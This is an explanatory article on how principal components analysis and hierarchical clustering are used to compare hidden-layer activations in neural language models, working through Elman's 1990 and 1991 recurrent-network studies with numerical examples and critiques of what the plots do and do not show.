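# Principal components analysis and the comparison of hidden-layer activations in neural language models

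## What hidden-layer activations are and how principal components summarise them

A language model is a program that takes in part of a text and estimates which word comes next. Current language models are neural networks, which consist of many simple numerical units joined by connections of varying strength. Training adjusts these strengths, called weights, to improve the predictions. A trained network may predict a plural verb after a plural subject even though nobody wrote rules of grammar into it, and researchers want to find out what information about the sentence the network holds that makes this possible. One way is to record the values of the units between input and output while the network processes text, and then compare the recordings.

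Much of this work goes back to Jeffrey Elman, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, San Diego. In *Finding Structure in Time*, Elman (1990) used hierarchical clustering to group activations recorded from a small network by their similarity. In *Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure*, Elman (1991) used principal components analysis (PCA). Researchers now apply both techniques to models with thousands of values per layer. Either technique will produce a result from any table of numbers, so the hard part is working out what a pattern in the activations shows about the network. That depends on where the numbers come from and what each technique does to them.

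### From words to activation vectors

Elman's 1990 word-predicting network had a vocabulary of 29 words. Each word entered the network as a list of 31 numbers, with a 1 in the position reserved for that word and 0 everywhere else (two positions were not assigned to any word). In this code, "boy" is no closer to "girl" than to "chase", so if the network ends up treating nouns alike, it must have learned to do so from the order of words in the training sentences. The output layer also had 31 units, and after training their values came close to the probabilities of the possible next words.

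The hidden layer lies between a network's input and output. Each hidden unit multiplies each incoming value by the weight of its connection, adds the results and passes the sum through a fixed function, which in Elman's 1990 networks kept every value between 0 and 1. A layer with *d* units therefore produces a list of *d* values at each position in a text, called the activation vector for that position. This vector can be treated as a point in a space with one axis per unit. Elman's 1990 network had 150 hidden units and the 1991 network had 70, so a thousand-word text would give a thousand points in 150 or 70 dimensions. Training sets targets only for the output units, so the hidden values can take any form that helps the prediction. This makes them worth inspecting, but they come with no labels.

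A predictor that had access to the current word alone would do badly. In "boys who Mary chases feed cats", the choice of "feed" over "feeds" depends on a word four places back. The simple recurrent network, Elman's design, deals with this by adding a set of context units, one for each hidden unit. After every word the network copies each hidden value to its context unit, and at the next word the context units feed back into the hidden layer together with the new input. Leaving out constants, the hidden activations at position *t* are

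h(t) = f( W x(t) + U h(t−1) )

where x(t) is the input word, W and U are trained weights and f is the function that keeps the values in bounds. Since h(t−1) depends in turn on h(t−2), the vector at any position can carry traces of everything that came before. It follows, as Elman pointed out, that the network has no representation of a word in isolation. There is only the word in its context, and "boy" as the subject of a sentence gives a different vector from "boy" as the object. The 1991 network also had a 10-unit layer on either side of the main hidden layer, according to Elman's diagram of it. The activation vectors in that study are those of the 70-unit layer in the middle.

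Today's large language models are mostly transformers, which have no context units. A transformer keeps a running vector at every position, the residual stream, and each layer adds something to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, write one layer's work as

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attn(h(ℓ−1)) + MLP(h′(ℓ))

Here ℓ is the layer number. Attn is the attention block, which brings in information from other positions in the text. MLP is a small network that processes each position separately, and h′(ℓ) is the stream after attention has made its addition. (The formula omits a rescaling step.) In this view of the transformer, for which the survey cites *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* by Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), the vector at a given layer is the initial code for the word plus everything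 the layers so far have added. Something large that an early layer adds can therefore stay in the vector through many later ones. Because a transformer has an activation vector for each position at each layer, a researcher who records activations has to choose the layer.

### Why single units may be unreadable

Studying these vectors one unit at a time sometimes works. Researchers who inspected recurrent networks by hand found units that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line. But a network does not have to represent each piece of information with its own unit. Hinton (1986) described distributed representations, in which each entity corresponds to a pattern over many units and each unit helps represent many entities.

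A network with only two hidden units can show the problem. Suppose that it has processed four kinds of word, and that after subtracting each unit's average the activation vectors are (3, 1) for a singular noun, (1, 3) for a plural noun, (−1, −3) for a singular verb and (−3, −1) for a plural verb. On unit 1 the nouns lie above zero and the verbs below, so a researcher who watched only this unit might well label it a noun detector. The separation is narrow, since the plural noun and the singular verb are only 2 apart, the same gap as between the two nouns. Unit 1 does not separate singulars from plurals, because the forms alternate between the two from 3 down to −3 and no single cut-off can divide them. Unit 2 also separates nouns from verbs but not singulars from plurals.

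Together, the two units encode whether a word is a noun or a verb and whether it is singular or plural. Their sum is 4 for each noun and −4 for each verb. Unit 1 minus unit 2 is 2 for each singular form and −2 for each plural. A unit in the next layer takes a weighted sum of its inputs, so it could compute either quantity in one step, even though a person would find these distinctions hard to see in the activations.

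In this example, the only difficulty is that the useful directions run at an angle to the axes. Elman expected the same of real hidden layers. He thought the directions along which activations vary informatively need not line up with any one unit, and this is what he meant by a distributed representation. Large models may add a worse complication. Barez and colleagues report that single units often respond strongly to several seemingly unrelated concepts. They discuss a possible cause called superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them nearly perpendicular directions. If that is right, no rotation can give every feature its own axis, because there are more features than axes. Barez and colleagues treat superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, and they cite work in which units responded to several concepts even though there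 were enough units for each concept to have its own.

Another reason to doubt that single coordinates of the residual stream are meaningful is that no operation in the idealised transformer treats one coordinate differently from another. One could therefore rotate the whole space, adjust the weights to match and get the same predictions. In practice, however, some coordinates do stand out. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* tentatively attributes this to Adam, a training procedure that scales its adjustments to the weights separately for each dimension.

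### Comparing activation vectors

If single units are unreliable, one can compare whole vectors. The plainest measure is Euclidean distance, the straight-line distance between two points:

distance(a, b) = √( Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ)² )

In the four-word example the two nouns are √8 ≈ 2.83 apart, and so are the two verbs. The singular noun and the singular verb are 5.66 apart. Cosine similarity ignores the lengths of the vectors and measures only the angle between them:

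cosine(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

where a · b is the sum of the products of matching entries and |a| is the length of a. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. The two nouns have a cosine of 0.6, and the singular noun and plural verb a cosine of −1. Elman used the cosine to compare the network's outputs with the true probabilities of the next words, because two lists can have the same shape and differ only in scale.

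Unlike Euclidean distance, the cosine depends on where zero is. If we add 5 to every activation in the example, all the distances stay the same, but the singular noun is now at (8, 6), the plural verb is at (2, 4), and their cosine has risen from −1 to 0.89. Raw activations rarely average zero, and in a network whose units all lie between 0 and 1, no raw cosine can be negative. A high cosine between two raw activation vectors may therefore reflect little more than an average that all the vectors share.

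Whichever measure is used, a comparison is hard to interpret if the inputs differ in several ways at once. Researchers therefore use minimal pairs, which are two inputs that differ in only one respect. Two of Elman's 1991 test sentences come close: "boy who boys chase chases boy" and "boys who boys chase chase boy". (The main verb also changes, to agree with its subject.) The vectors at the first word will differ because the inputs do. The next three words, "who boys chase", are the same in both sentences, so any difference between the vectors at those positions must come from the first word, through the context units. Even this does not prove that the network has learned to track number, since a network with random weights also passes some trace of earlier words forward.

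Hundreds of vectors have too many pairwise distances to read one by one, but hierarchical clustering can arrange them in a tree. The procedure starts with each vector as its own cluster, joins the two closest clusters, calculates the distances from the new cluster to the others (by averaging, for instance) and repeats until one cluster is left. The height of each join shows the distance between the two clusters. For the four words, the two nouns join at 2.83, as do the two verbs, and the noun and verb clusters join last, at about 6 with averaged distances.

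The tree correctly shows that part of speech makes a bigger difference than number, but it leaves out direction. Going from plural to singular moves both nouns and verbs by (2, −2). If the two verbs swapped places, the change would run in opposite directions for nouns and verbs, and the network would no longer have one common way of marking number. The tree would still group the same words and join them at the same heights. Elman similarly complained that clustering gives only an indirect picture of the space and plays down how the network moves from one state to the next as a sentence unfolds. Seeing that movement requires coordinates for each point, and 70 coordinates are too many to draw.

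### Principal components analysis

PCA summarises activation vectors with a small set of coordinates. It turns the axes so that the first new axis lies along the direction in which the points spread out most, the second along the direction of most remaining spread at right angles to the first, and so on. According to Jolliffe and Cadima (2016), in *Principal component analysis*, the earliest papers on the method were by the statisticians Karl Pearson, in 1901, and Harold Hotelling, in 1933.

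1. Run text through the trained network with its weights fixed, and collect *n* activation vectors of *d* values each. Write them as the rows of a table X.
2. Subtract from each column its mean, so that every unit averages zero.
3. Form the covariance matrix C = (1/n) XᵀX, a square table with *d* rows and *d* columns. Its diagonal holds the variance of each unit. The other entries hold the covariances, which are positive where two units tend to rise and fall together and negative where one rises as the other falls.
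4. Solve C v = λ v. The solutions v, each with length 1, are the eigenvectors of C, and each has a number λ, its eigenvalue.
5. Put the eigenvectors in order, largest λ first. These are the principal components.
6. Project each centred activation vector x on a component by computing x · v. The result is the vector's score, its position along that component.
7. Report each component's explained variance, λ divided by the sum of all the λ's.

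The equation in step 4 comes from maximising the spread of the points. Their variance along a direction v is the average of (x · v)², which equals vᵀC v. Lengthening v would increase this without limit, so the method fixes the length of v at 1. Maximising the variance under that constraint, using a Lagrange multiplier λ, gives C v = λ v. Substituting this into the expression for the variance gives vᵀC v = λ, so the eigenvalue is the variance along its component. Each later component solves the same problem but must also be perpendicular to the earlier ones.

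For the four words, both units have variance (9 + 1 + 1 + 9)/4 = 5, and their covariance is (3 + 3 + 3 + 3)/4 = 3. The covariance matrix has 5 on the diagonal and 3 elsewhere, so its eigenvalues λ satisfy (5 − λ)² = 9, which gives 8 and 2. The first component is the direction (1, 1)/√2 and the second is (1, −1)/√2. These are the sum and the difference from before, scaled to length 1.

| Word form | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Score on component 1 | Score on component 2 |
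|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular noun | 3 | 1 | 2.83 | 1.41 |
| Plural noun | 1 | 3 | 2.83 | −1.41 |
| Singular verb | −1 | −3 | −2.83 | 1.41 |
| Plural verb | −3 | −1 | −2.83 | −1.41 |

Component 1 accounts for 80% (8/10) of the variance and separates nouns from verbs and nothing else. Component 2 accounts for the remaining 20% and separates singular from plural. PCA had no access to the labels. A person named the components "part of speech" and "number" after looking at where the words fell on each component. If the verbs swapped places, a change the clustering tree could not distinguish, component 2 would put the singular noun with the plural verb, which would show that nouns and verbs had no common code for number.

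The sign of a component is arbitrary, because −v solves the equation as well as v does, so "positive for singular" has no meaning beyond a single analysis. Many programs divide by n − 1 where the formula above has n, which changes every eigenvalue by the same factor but does not change the directions or percentages. Centring (step 2) matters because without it, adding 5 to every activation in the example would raise the first direction's share from 80% to 97%, even though the words would differ from one another no more than before.

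Explained variance also depends on which vectors go into the table. A PCA of the two nouns alone has just one component, singular against plural, which explains 100% of the variance. Grammatical number's share has risen from 20% to 100%, although the network and the difference between the nouns are the same. This happens because *n* centred points can vary in at most *n* − 1 directions. A PCA of ten vectors from a layer with 4,000 dimensions will therefore explain all the variance with nine components, whatever the network has learned. Elman avoided this by computing the components from the whole training set and then projecting a few test sentences onto them.

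### What PCA assumes

The first *q* principal components summarise the full vectors in the sense that no other set of *q* linear coordinates can rebuild them with a smaller average squared error. In the example, keeping only component 1 turns both nouns into (2, 2) and both verbs into (−2, −2), with an average squared error of 2, the eigenvalue of the component left out. No other single direction gives a smaller error, but this summary loses all information about grammatical number. Whether it also describes the network well depends on assumptions that Shlens (2014) sets out in *A Tutorial on Principal Component Analysis*.

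PCA assumes that the structure of interest lies along straight lines. Shlens gives the example of a person on a Ferris wheel. The angle of the wheel completely describes the person's position, but PCA cannot recover it. If the positions are spread evenly round the circle, PCA finds two components with equal variance and arbitrary directions. Elman similarly cautioned that later layers of a network may combine the components in non-linear ways, so a plot of the components can give an incomplete picture of the computation.

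The components must also be perpendicular, even when the directions that represent a network's own distinctions are not. If the four words move to (3, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−3, −1), the step from verb to noun runs along unit 1 alone, while the step from plural to singular raises both units equally, so the two directions are 45 degrees apart. The first component is about 13 degrees away from the part-of-speech direction and accounts for 87% of the variance. The second must be perpendicular to the first, so it is 58 degrees away from the number direction. Both components therefore mix part of speech with number, and it would be wrong to read either as one of the network's own categories.

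The most contentious assumption is that a direction's variance indicates its importance. Introductory texts still teach this as a principle, and *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) describes high-variance directions as carrying more useful structural information. Shlens calls the assumption strong and sometimes incorrect. Barez and colleagues object that, in neural networks in particular, much of the information of interest depends on context and variance alone cannot capture it. Variance also measures only how much the activations move along a direction, but the effect of that movement on the prediction depends on the weights that lead out of the layer. A direction with little variance and large outgoing weights can therefore affect the prediction more than one with high variance and small outgoing weights.

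Variance depends on scale as well. If one unit's values vary much more widely than the others', the first component will tend to line up with that unit. Jolliffe and Cadima describe the usual remedy of dividing each variable by its standard deviation before the analysis, and note that this changes the components and their percentages of variance. Rescaling may not matter much for units whose values all lie between 0 and 1. Values in a transformer's residual stream have no such bounds, and a single extreme value can dominate the first component.

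A component's rank by variance is a poor guide to whether it is worth looking at. Elman plotted the first component against the eleventh to show how the 1991 network separated relative clauses from main clauses.

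## Elman's 1990 network: comparing the activations of words in different contexts

Elman's cluster analysis had a precedent in NETtalk, a network that learned to turn English spelling into speech sounds. Sejnowski and Rosenberg (1987), in *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text*, gave the network seven letters at a time and trained it to produce the sound of the middle one. It had 80 hidden units and no context units, so its only context was the six neighbouring letters. They analysed a version that had reached 95% accuracy on 1,000 common words. One hidden unit responded only to vowels, but most were involved in several regularities, so examining units individually revealed little.

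Sejnowski and Rosenberg compared whole vectors of hidden activations. They listed 79 pairings of a letter with a sound, such as "c" pronounced as "k", and averaged the hidden activations for each pairing over every place where it occurred. They then clustered the 79 averages by Euclidean distance, which produced a tree that separated vowels from consonants completely. Below that split, the vowels grouped mainly by letter and the consonants more by sound. Three networks that started from different random weights also ended up with completely different weights, but their trees had the same main branches.

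The grouping therefore did not depend on one particular training run, but it could still have come from how the experimenters coded the data. NETtalk's output units stood for features of pronunciation such as voicing and vowel height, so the training targets for two vowels already resembled each other. Rosenberg (1987), in *Revealing the Structure of NETtalk's Internal Representations*, removed this source of similarity by giving every sound its own output unit. The tree still split into vowels and consonants, with two exceptions, and the vowels now divided by tongue position. But Rosenberg also found that much of the pattern among the vowels was already present in which letters English spelling tends to use for which vowels. A network that did little more than pass its input along might show some of the same pattern. Sejnowski and Rosenberg do not report a comparison with an untrained network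 given the same spellings.

### Predicting the next word

Elman coded the 29 words so that each was equally different from every other, and he used the same codes for the training targets. Any similarity between the hidden activations for "boy" and "girl" therefore had to come from the order of the words, not from their codes.

The word order in Elman's training data came from a small sentence generator. Elman sorted the vocabulary into classes such as human nouns, food nouns and verbs of destruction, and wrote templates specifying which classes could follow one another, for example human noun, "eat", food noun. The program picked templates at random and filled them with random words of the right class until it had 10,000 sentences of two or three words. Elman joined these into one stream of 27,354 words with no markers between sentences, as in "woman smash plate cat move man break car boy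 move girl eat bread". He trained the network to predict the next word at each point in the stream, going through the whole stream six times.

A network that turns all its output units off gets an error of 1.0 on Elman's measure, and the trained network got 0.88. Its error was this high because nobody could predict the exact next word in the stream. After "woman smash" the next word might be "plate" or "glass", and the best a network can do is give each possible word its correct probability. Elman calculated those probabilities by finding, for each position in the stream, all the sentences that were identical up to that point and counting what came next. Measured against these probabilities, the network's error fell to 0.053, and the average cosine between its output and the probabilities was 0.916, an angle of about 24 degrees.

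Elman measured the score of 0.916 on the training sentences, so it does not show whether the network had learned classes of words or memorised particular sequences. He also gives no baseline, such as the score of a network without context units, so it is hard to tell how much of the score required memory of earlier words. He then examined the hidden layer because he expected to find general classes there if the network had learned them.

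### Averaging by word

The analysis had four steps:

1. Freeze the weights, so that nothing changes during the recording.
2. Run the whole stream through the network once more and save the hidden activations at every word. This gave 27,354 vectors of 150 values.
3. Average all the vectors for the same word, whatever its context, which leaves 29 vectors.
4. Cluster the 29 averages.

The tree split first into verbs and nouns. The verbs divided by whether they always, sometimes or never took an object. The nouns divided into animate and inanimate, and each group divided further. Since Elman had written the classes into the generator, he could check the tree against them. The table below lists the positions that his templates allow for each noun group.

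| Group in the tree | Words | Can begin a sentence? | Can end a sentence after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | man, woman, boy, girl | Yes | verbs like "chase", or "eat" with a large animal as subject |
| Small animals | mouse, cat, dog | Yes | verbs like "chase", or "eat" with a large animal as subject |
| Large animals | lion, dragon, monster | Yes | (never) |
| Other objects | book, rock, car | Yes | verbs like "smell" or "move" |
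| Food | bread, cookie, sandwich | No | "eat" |
| Breakables | plate, glass | No | verbs like "smash" |

(The templates are a good guide to the data but not an exact one. Elman's text mentions 15 of them and his table lists 16, and his sample of the stream includes "dog move mouse", which fits none.)

The tree closely matches the generator. However, Elman supplied the labels on the branches, and he stressed that the network had no access to what the words refer to. "Food" in this tree means only "words that turn up after 'eat'". He quoted the psychologist Jay McClelland's remark that the task is like trying to learn a language by listening to the radio.

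Marcus (1998), a psychologist and critic of such models, explains in *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism* how training can produce these groups. He considers a network that reads "John" and "Bill" in the same sentence frames. Whenever "John" is the input, training adjusts the weights from John's input unit so that the hidden layer better predicts the next word. The same words follow "Bill", so the weights from Bill's input unit change in much the same way. By the end of training, the two sets of weights are nearly identical, and the two words produce nearly identical hidden activations. If this is how the branches in Elman's tree arose, the tree reflects something the network learned.

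### Plate's objection

Such a tree can also appear without any learning, as Elman reports in a footnote, crediting Tony Plate. Hidden activations depend heavily on the preceding words, and words of the same class tend to follow the same words. The average activation over all the contexts of "boy" will resemble the average for "girl" because both contain the same mixture of earlier words.

Even an untrained network can produce separate noun and verb clusters, because nouns and verbs come after different words. If we ignore the squashing function f, each activation vector is the sum of a part from the current word, W x(t), and a part from the context, U h(t−1). The weights are random before training, so the word parts are random too. If the word parts of any two words are 4 apart, the average vectors for "boy" and "girl" are also 4 apart, because the two words have the same average context.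 The same is true of two verbs with the same subjects. If the average context parts for nouns and verbs are 3 apart, in a direction perpendicular to the difference between the word parts, then the average vectors for "boy" and "chase" are √(4² + 3²) = 5 apart. A clustering program will therefore join the nouns at 4, the verbs at 4, and the two groups at 5, producing a tree with a noun branch and a verb branch.

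In the footnote, Elman also proposes clustering the individual occurrences without averaging them first, as a check. Every occurrence of "boy" should then be closer to other occurrences of "boy" than to those of any other word. He did this for all the saved vectors. The tree was too large to print, but he reports that its upper part was the same as before and that each word's branch now divided further into its separate occurrences. No occurrence ended up in another word's branch.

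This answers part of the objection. It shows that the 29 averages were fair summaries, since the occurrences of each word really do lie together. It does not show that the classes above the words came from learning. An untrained network could pass the same check, provided that the current word had a stronger effect on the hidden layer than the context did. And the upper branches can carry the same artefact even when nobody averages the vectors beforehand. Elman does not state his rule for joining clusters, but suppose that the program compares two words by the average squared distance between their occurrences. For any two sets of points a and b,

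average of |a − b|² = |mean of a − mean of b|² + spread of a + spread of b

where the spread of a set is the average squared distance of its points from their mean. The distance between the two averages is still in the formula, and so is whatever Plate was worried about.

For some classes, the problem does not depend on averaging. In the templates, a food noun always follows "eat", so individual occurrences of "bread", "cookie" and "sandwich" would tend to group together in any network that passes on some trace of the previous word.

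The division of the verbs is harder to explain in this way. Elman's tree sorts them by their objects, and an object comes after its verb, so it cannot have affected the activations recorded at the verb. Distinguishing these verbs would help a network predict the next word. But the verb classes also differ in their subjects. Verbs like "sleep" have only human subjects in the templates, while "move" also takes animals and objects like rocks, so the preceding words could produce some of this grouping. The direct test is to run the same analysis on a network with random weights, which Elman does not report doing. Later researchers did, and found clusters in the random network as well.

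### The same word in different positions

Clustering the individual occurrences also let Elman see how the network treats one word in different contexts, which he could not see from the averages. Linguists distinguish a type, such as the word "boy", from its tokens, the separate occurrences of "boy" in a text. A conventional computer program can easily keep the two apart by attaching an index to each occurrence. Elman's network has no indices, but he reports that it produced a slightly different activation vector for every token of a word.

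Within the branch for "boy", Elman found that tokens at the beginning of a sentence mostly grouped together, as did tokens at the end. The branch for "girl" had the same arrangement, again with some exceptions. He attributed this to the preceding words. Tokens at the end of a sentence follow a verb and group by how similar the words before them are, while tokens at the beginning follow the end of an unrelated sentence, which is effectively noise.

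The distinction also helps the network predict the next word. The stream has no full stops, so "boy" is followed by a verb when it begins a sentence and by the first noun of the next sentence when it ends one. A network that gave "boy" the same activations in both positions would make the same prediction in both, so a network that predicted this stream well would very likely separate the two.

Elman went further and suggested that the difference between positions is the same for every word. As he put it, John₁ stands in the same spatial relationship to John₂ as Mary₁ does to Mary₂. If this is right, the network has something like a general code for position that it can combine with any noun. But the two branches are weak evidence for this, because a clustering tree doesn't show the direction in which activations differ.

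Even if the directions do match, the match might not be something the network learned. Take two contexts that leave the hidden layer in states c₁ and c₂, and leave out f again. Then

h(boy after c₁) − h(boy after c₂) = U(c₁ − c₂) = h(girl after c₁) − h(girl after c₂)

The word part cancels, so the step from one context to the other is exactly the same for "boy" and "girl", whatever the weights are. In the real network, f is nonlinear, so the steps will differ somewhat. But they will still be roughly parallel, because a simple recurrent network adds the context to the word even before training. Training can change the size of the step and its effect on the predictions, but neither is visible in the tree.

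### A word the network had never seen

Elman also tested the network on a new word, "zog". The input code had two unused positions, and he describes giving "zog" a pattern that had not appeared in training. He generated another 10,000 sentences, with "zog" replacing "man" throughout. He ran them once through the trained network with its weights frozen, then repeated the cluster analysis. In the new tree, "zog" appeared among the human nouns, where "man" had been.

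Elman compared this to the way people guess the meaning of an unfamiliar word from the words around it. He wrote that in some contexts the network predicts "man" or something very similar, and that the activations for "zog" reflect that prediction.

How much of this came from the context? The rule for training the weights gives a fairly clear answer. As Marcus sets it out, each training step changes a weight by

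change = learning rate × error signal × activation of the sending unit

If an input unit is always at 0 during training, the weights leading out of it never change. If "zog" used one of the spare units, those weights still had their starting values, which are normally random. In *Generalization, simple recurrent networks, and the emergence of structure*, a 1998 reply to Marcus, Elman says instead that the weight from an unused input tends toward 0. On either account, the input for "zog" contained no information that it belonged with "man", so only the context put it among the human nouns.

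That makes "zog" a very clean case of what Plate described. "Zog" was deliberately given the same contexts as "man", so the average context part of its activations had to resemble that of the other human nouns. Every word in an untrained network is in the same position, because its own weights are random and only its context can group it with similar words. One would therefore expect at least some of the same grouping there.

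Only the sentences in which "zog" is the object could have provided context that marked it as human. The activations at "zog" are recorded before the next word arrives, so a sentence such as "zog think" cannot help, even though only humans think in Elman's sentences. At the beginning of a sentence the preceding words are noise, and Elman says that the network can have no useful expectation there beyond some noun or other. As objects, humans and small animals follow the same verbs, and the templates differ only in the subject, since humans chase humans and animals chase animals. To distinguish "woman chase zog" from "cat chase zog", the activations have to preserve some trace of a word two places back. If "zog" was grouped with the humans because of this trace, the context units had carried information about the subject past the verb.

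The difference between the averages for human and small-animal nouns could also come from their positions in the sentence. Seven of the nine places for human nouns in the printed templates begin a sentence, as do four of the six for small-animal nouns. If the generator chose all templates equally often, about 78% of the tokens of a human noun would begin a sentence, against 67% for a small animal. An average over all tokens mixes the two positions in those proportions, so the averages would differ even if the network retained no information about the subject. Comparing "zog" with "man" and "mouse" in matched sentences would avoid this problem, but Elman does not report doing so.

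The test also covers only what happens when "zog" is the input. Predicting a word depends on a separate set of weights, and if "zog" used a spare position, its output unit had a target of 0 throughout training. The network therefore probably would not predict "zog" after "woman chase", however similar its hidden activations were to those for "man". Marcus found this type of failure in a network he trained on sentences like "a rose is a rose" and "a tulip is a tulip". Given "a blicket is a", the network did not predict "blicket", although people usually do. He concluded that such networks cannot extend such a rule to a word outside their training.

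Elman replied that these failures come from giving each word its own unit, which he had done partly to make the task harder. If each word's code is instead spread over many units, a new word can consist of units the network has already used. He reported that he had repeated the 1990 simulation with random codes of this type and obtained a similar tree. He argued that the remaining limit was not troubling, because animals also fail to perceive what they have never been exposed to. He cited cats that grew up without seeing horizontal stripes and did not develop the brain cells that respond to them.

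Elman's reply includes a test that is probably better than "zog", because it involves a word the network had learned something about. He trained a network on 1,000 sentences in which "boy" was sometimes the subject but never the object, while other human nouns appeared in both roles. He then examined its predictions after "the girl talks to". After 1,000 and 5,000 training trials, the network gave "boy" much less weight than the other human nouns. After 10,000 trials, it predicted "boy" as a possible object, even though the word had never appeared in that role in training. This result concerns the network's behaviour, and an average over contexts could not have produced it.

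Elman attributed the network's handling of "boy" to the word's hidden activations, which a cluster analysis grouped with those for other human nouns. He argued that the network therefore treats "boy" as it treats similar words. It is not obvious that the cluster tree supports this explanation.

The vectors in the tree come from positions where "boy" is the input. The prediction of "boy" after "to" depends on the activations when "to" is the input and on the weights leading into the output unit for "boy". Marcus points out that training adjusts these weights separately from those for every other word. The clusters and the prediction may both result from the sentence frames that "boy" shares with other human nouns, without the clusters causing the prediction.

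### What clustering leaves out

At the end of the 1990 paper, Elman named a different limit: clustering loses the order of the network's states in time. "Woman smash plate" gives three vectors, and the tree puts them in three distant branches with nothing to connect them. Shuffling all 27,354 vectors before the analysis would not change the groups.

This is a serious omission for a network designed to carry information from one word to the next. Elman proposed running a PCA on the activations and plotting how they moved along the most important components.

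## Elman's 1991 network: following sentences along principal components

In his 1991 study, Elman tested whether a simple recurrent network can keep track of one clause while it processes another. Sentences of two or three words are too short for this, so he wrote a grammar in which a subject and its verb could be many words apart. He trained a network on sentences from this grammar, ran a PCA on the hidden activations, and plotted how they moved from word to word.

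### A grammar with clauses inside clauses

The vocabulary consisted of four nouns in singular and plural ("boy", "girl", "cat" and "dog"), the names "John" and "Mary", six verbs in two forms each, the word "who" and a full stop. (That makes 24 items, although the text of the paper gives 23.) As in 1990, each item had its own input unit, so nothing in the input marked a word as a noun or as a plural. There were no articles. The grammar had four rules:

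- A sentence is a noun phrase, a verb phrase and a full stop.
- A noun phrase is a name, a noun, or a noun with a relative clause.
- A verb phrase is a verb, with or without a noun phrase after it.
- A relative clause is "who" followed by a verb phrase, or by a noun phrase and a verb phrase.

A relative clause can contain a noun phrase that has its own relative clause, so the rules allow any depth of nesting. Verbs must agree with their subjects in number, and they fall into three classes: "chase" and "feed" require an object, "see" and "hear" can take one, and "walk" and "live" never take one.

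Relative clauses complicate both of these requirements. In "dog who cat chases sees girl", no noun follows "chases" because its object is the dog at the start of the sentence. Adding one, as in "dog who cat chases dog sees girl", makes the sentence ungrammatical. Agreement is harder still in "boys who girls who dogs chase see hear", where the dogs chase, the girls see and the boys hear. The verbs come in the reverse order of their subjects. A conventional program would handle this with a stack, adding each subject to a list and removing the latest one when a verb arrives. A simple recurrent network has only its current hidden activations and a copy of those from the previous word.

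### Training and accuracy

In pilot runs, the network failed to learn the task when its training data included the full range of complex sentences from the start. Elman therefore trained it in four phases, each with a new set of 10,000 sentences that the network went through five times.

| Phase | Sentences with relative clauses | Mean length in words | Longest sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 3.46 | 4 |
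| 2 | 25% | 3.92 | 13 |
| 3 | 50% | 4.38 | 13 |
| 4 | 75% | 6.02 | 16 |

(The lengths include the full stop.)

He then froze the weights and tested the network on new sentences, generated in the same way as those of phase 4. The average cosine between its outputs and the true probabilities of the next words was 0.852, an angle of about 32 degrees. The 1990 network had scored 0.916, but its language was much simpler and it was tested on the sentences it was trained on. Training reduced the 1991 network's error, on his measure, from 12.45 to 0.177. A network that activated all its output units equally would have an error of at least 1.92.

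Some predictions were bad, even though the mean cosine was 0.852. The cosines had a standard deviation of 0.259, and since no cosine can be higher than 1, some must have been about 0.4 or lower to produce that spread. Elman does not report at which positions these occurred.

The predictions that he does show are good. After "boy", the network predicted a singular verb or "who". After "boy lives" it predicted a full stop, after "boy chases" a noun, and after "boy sees" either of the two. His hardest example is "boys who Mary chases feed cats". In a simple sentence, a noun always follows "Mary chases", but here the network predicted a plural verb, which is correct. (The text has "singular" at this point, evidently a slip, since the verb must agree with "boys".)

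The quarter of the test set without relative clauses must have consisted almost entirely of sentences repeated from training, because the grammar allows only 440 such simple sentences. Each of the ten possible subjects can take six verbs. Two of these verbs need one of ten objects, which gives 20 sentences, two can take an object or not, which gives 22, and two take no object, which gives 2. That makes 44 sentences for each subject. Phase 1 of training had 10,000 sentences, so each simple sentence occurred about 23 times on average. The complex sentences are a better test because many more of them are possible. Elman states that none of the complex sentences in his PCA plots had occurred in training.

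### Number along component 2

Elman looked at trajectories partly because of the faults he found with clustering. He also suggested that the network's knowledge of grammar might lie partly in how it moves between states, because a grammatical sequence of words takes it through a series of states that an ungrammatical sequence does not. Two states can be close together and still allow different continuations.

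He first looked at agreement, using four sentences:

- "boys hear boys"
- "boy hears boys"
- "boy who boys chase chases boy"
- "boys who boys chase chase boy"

Elman inspected the trajectories along various components and picked out the second. In the two short sentences, the paths along component 2 differ slightly at the first word and converge once the network has processed the verb. In the two long sentences, they stay apart through "who boys chase", where the inputs are the same, and converge at the main verb.

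The network's prediction depends only on its current hidden activations, so if it predicts "chases" after "boy who boys chase" and "chase" after "boys who boys chase", the two activation vectors at that point must differ. The plot shows that part of the difference lies along a single high-variance component. It also rules out one simple explanation, that component 2 records the number of the latest noun, because the noun in the relative clause is "boys" in both sentences and the paths stay apart when the network reaches it.

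The timing suggests that training shaped this memory. If we leave out the squashing function f, a difference *d* between two states becomes U*d* after one shared word, U²*d* after two and U³*d* after three. In a network with small random weights, the difference would shrink at each step. Elman's paths stay apart for three shared words and then meet at the main verb, where the inputs differ again. Fading alone would not produce this. The direct way to check would have been to plot the same sentences for an untrained network, which Elman did not do.

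Elman describes component 2 as marking the number of the main-clause subject. In this grammar, the noun of the main subject is always the first word of the sentence, so the plots would look the same if component 2 marked the number of the first word. The plots also don't show how the network handles the hardest part of the task, which is keeping two subjects apart when neither verb has appeared yet. After "boy who boys", for example, one subject is singular and the other is plural. One could test this by changing the number of the second noun while keeping the first constant, as in "boy who boy chases" and "boy who boys chase", and checking whether component 2 stays the same. Elman does not report this comparison.

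The figure shows the two paths meeting at the verb on only one of 70 components, so it does not establish that the network has discarded the number of the subject. In *Language as a dynamical system*, a later account of the same network, Elman (1995) says that once the verb has arrived "the two sentences are identical", because the number of the subject no longer matters for prediction. He takes this as a sign that the network keeps information only for as long as the task requires. But the relative-clause plots, discussed below, show the same network retaining information it did not need.

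### Verb classes and noun roles along components 1 and 3

To compare verb classes, Elman plotted "boy walks", "boy sees boy" and "boy chases boy" in the plane of components 1 and 3. The three verbs lie at different places in the plane, which he calls a systematic displacement. The nouns also separate by role, with subjects at the upper right and objects below them. Component 4, which this plot does not show, distinguishes nouns from verbs.

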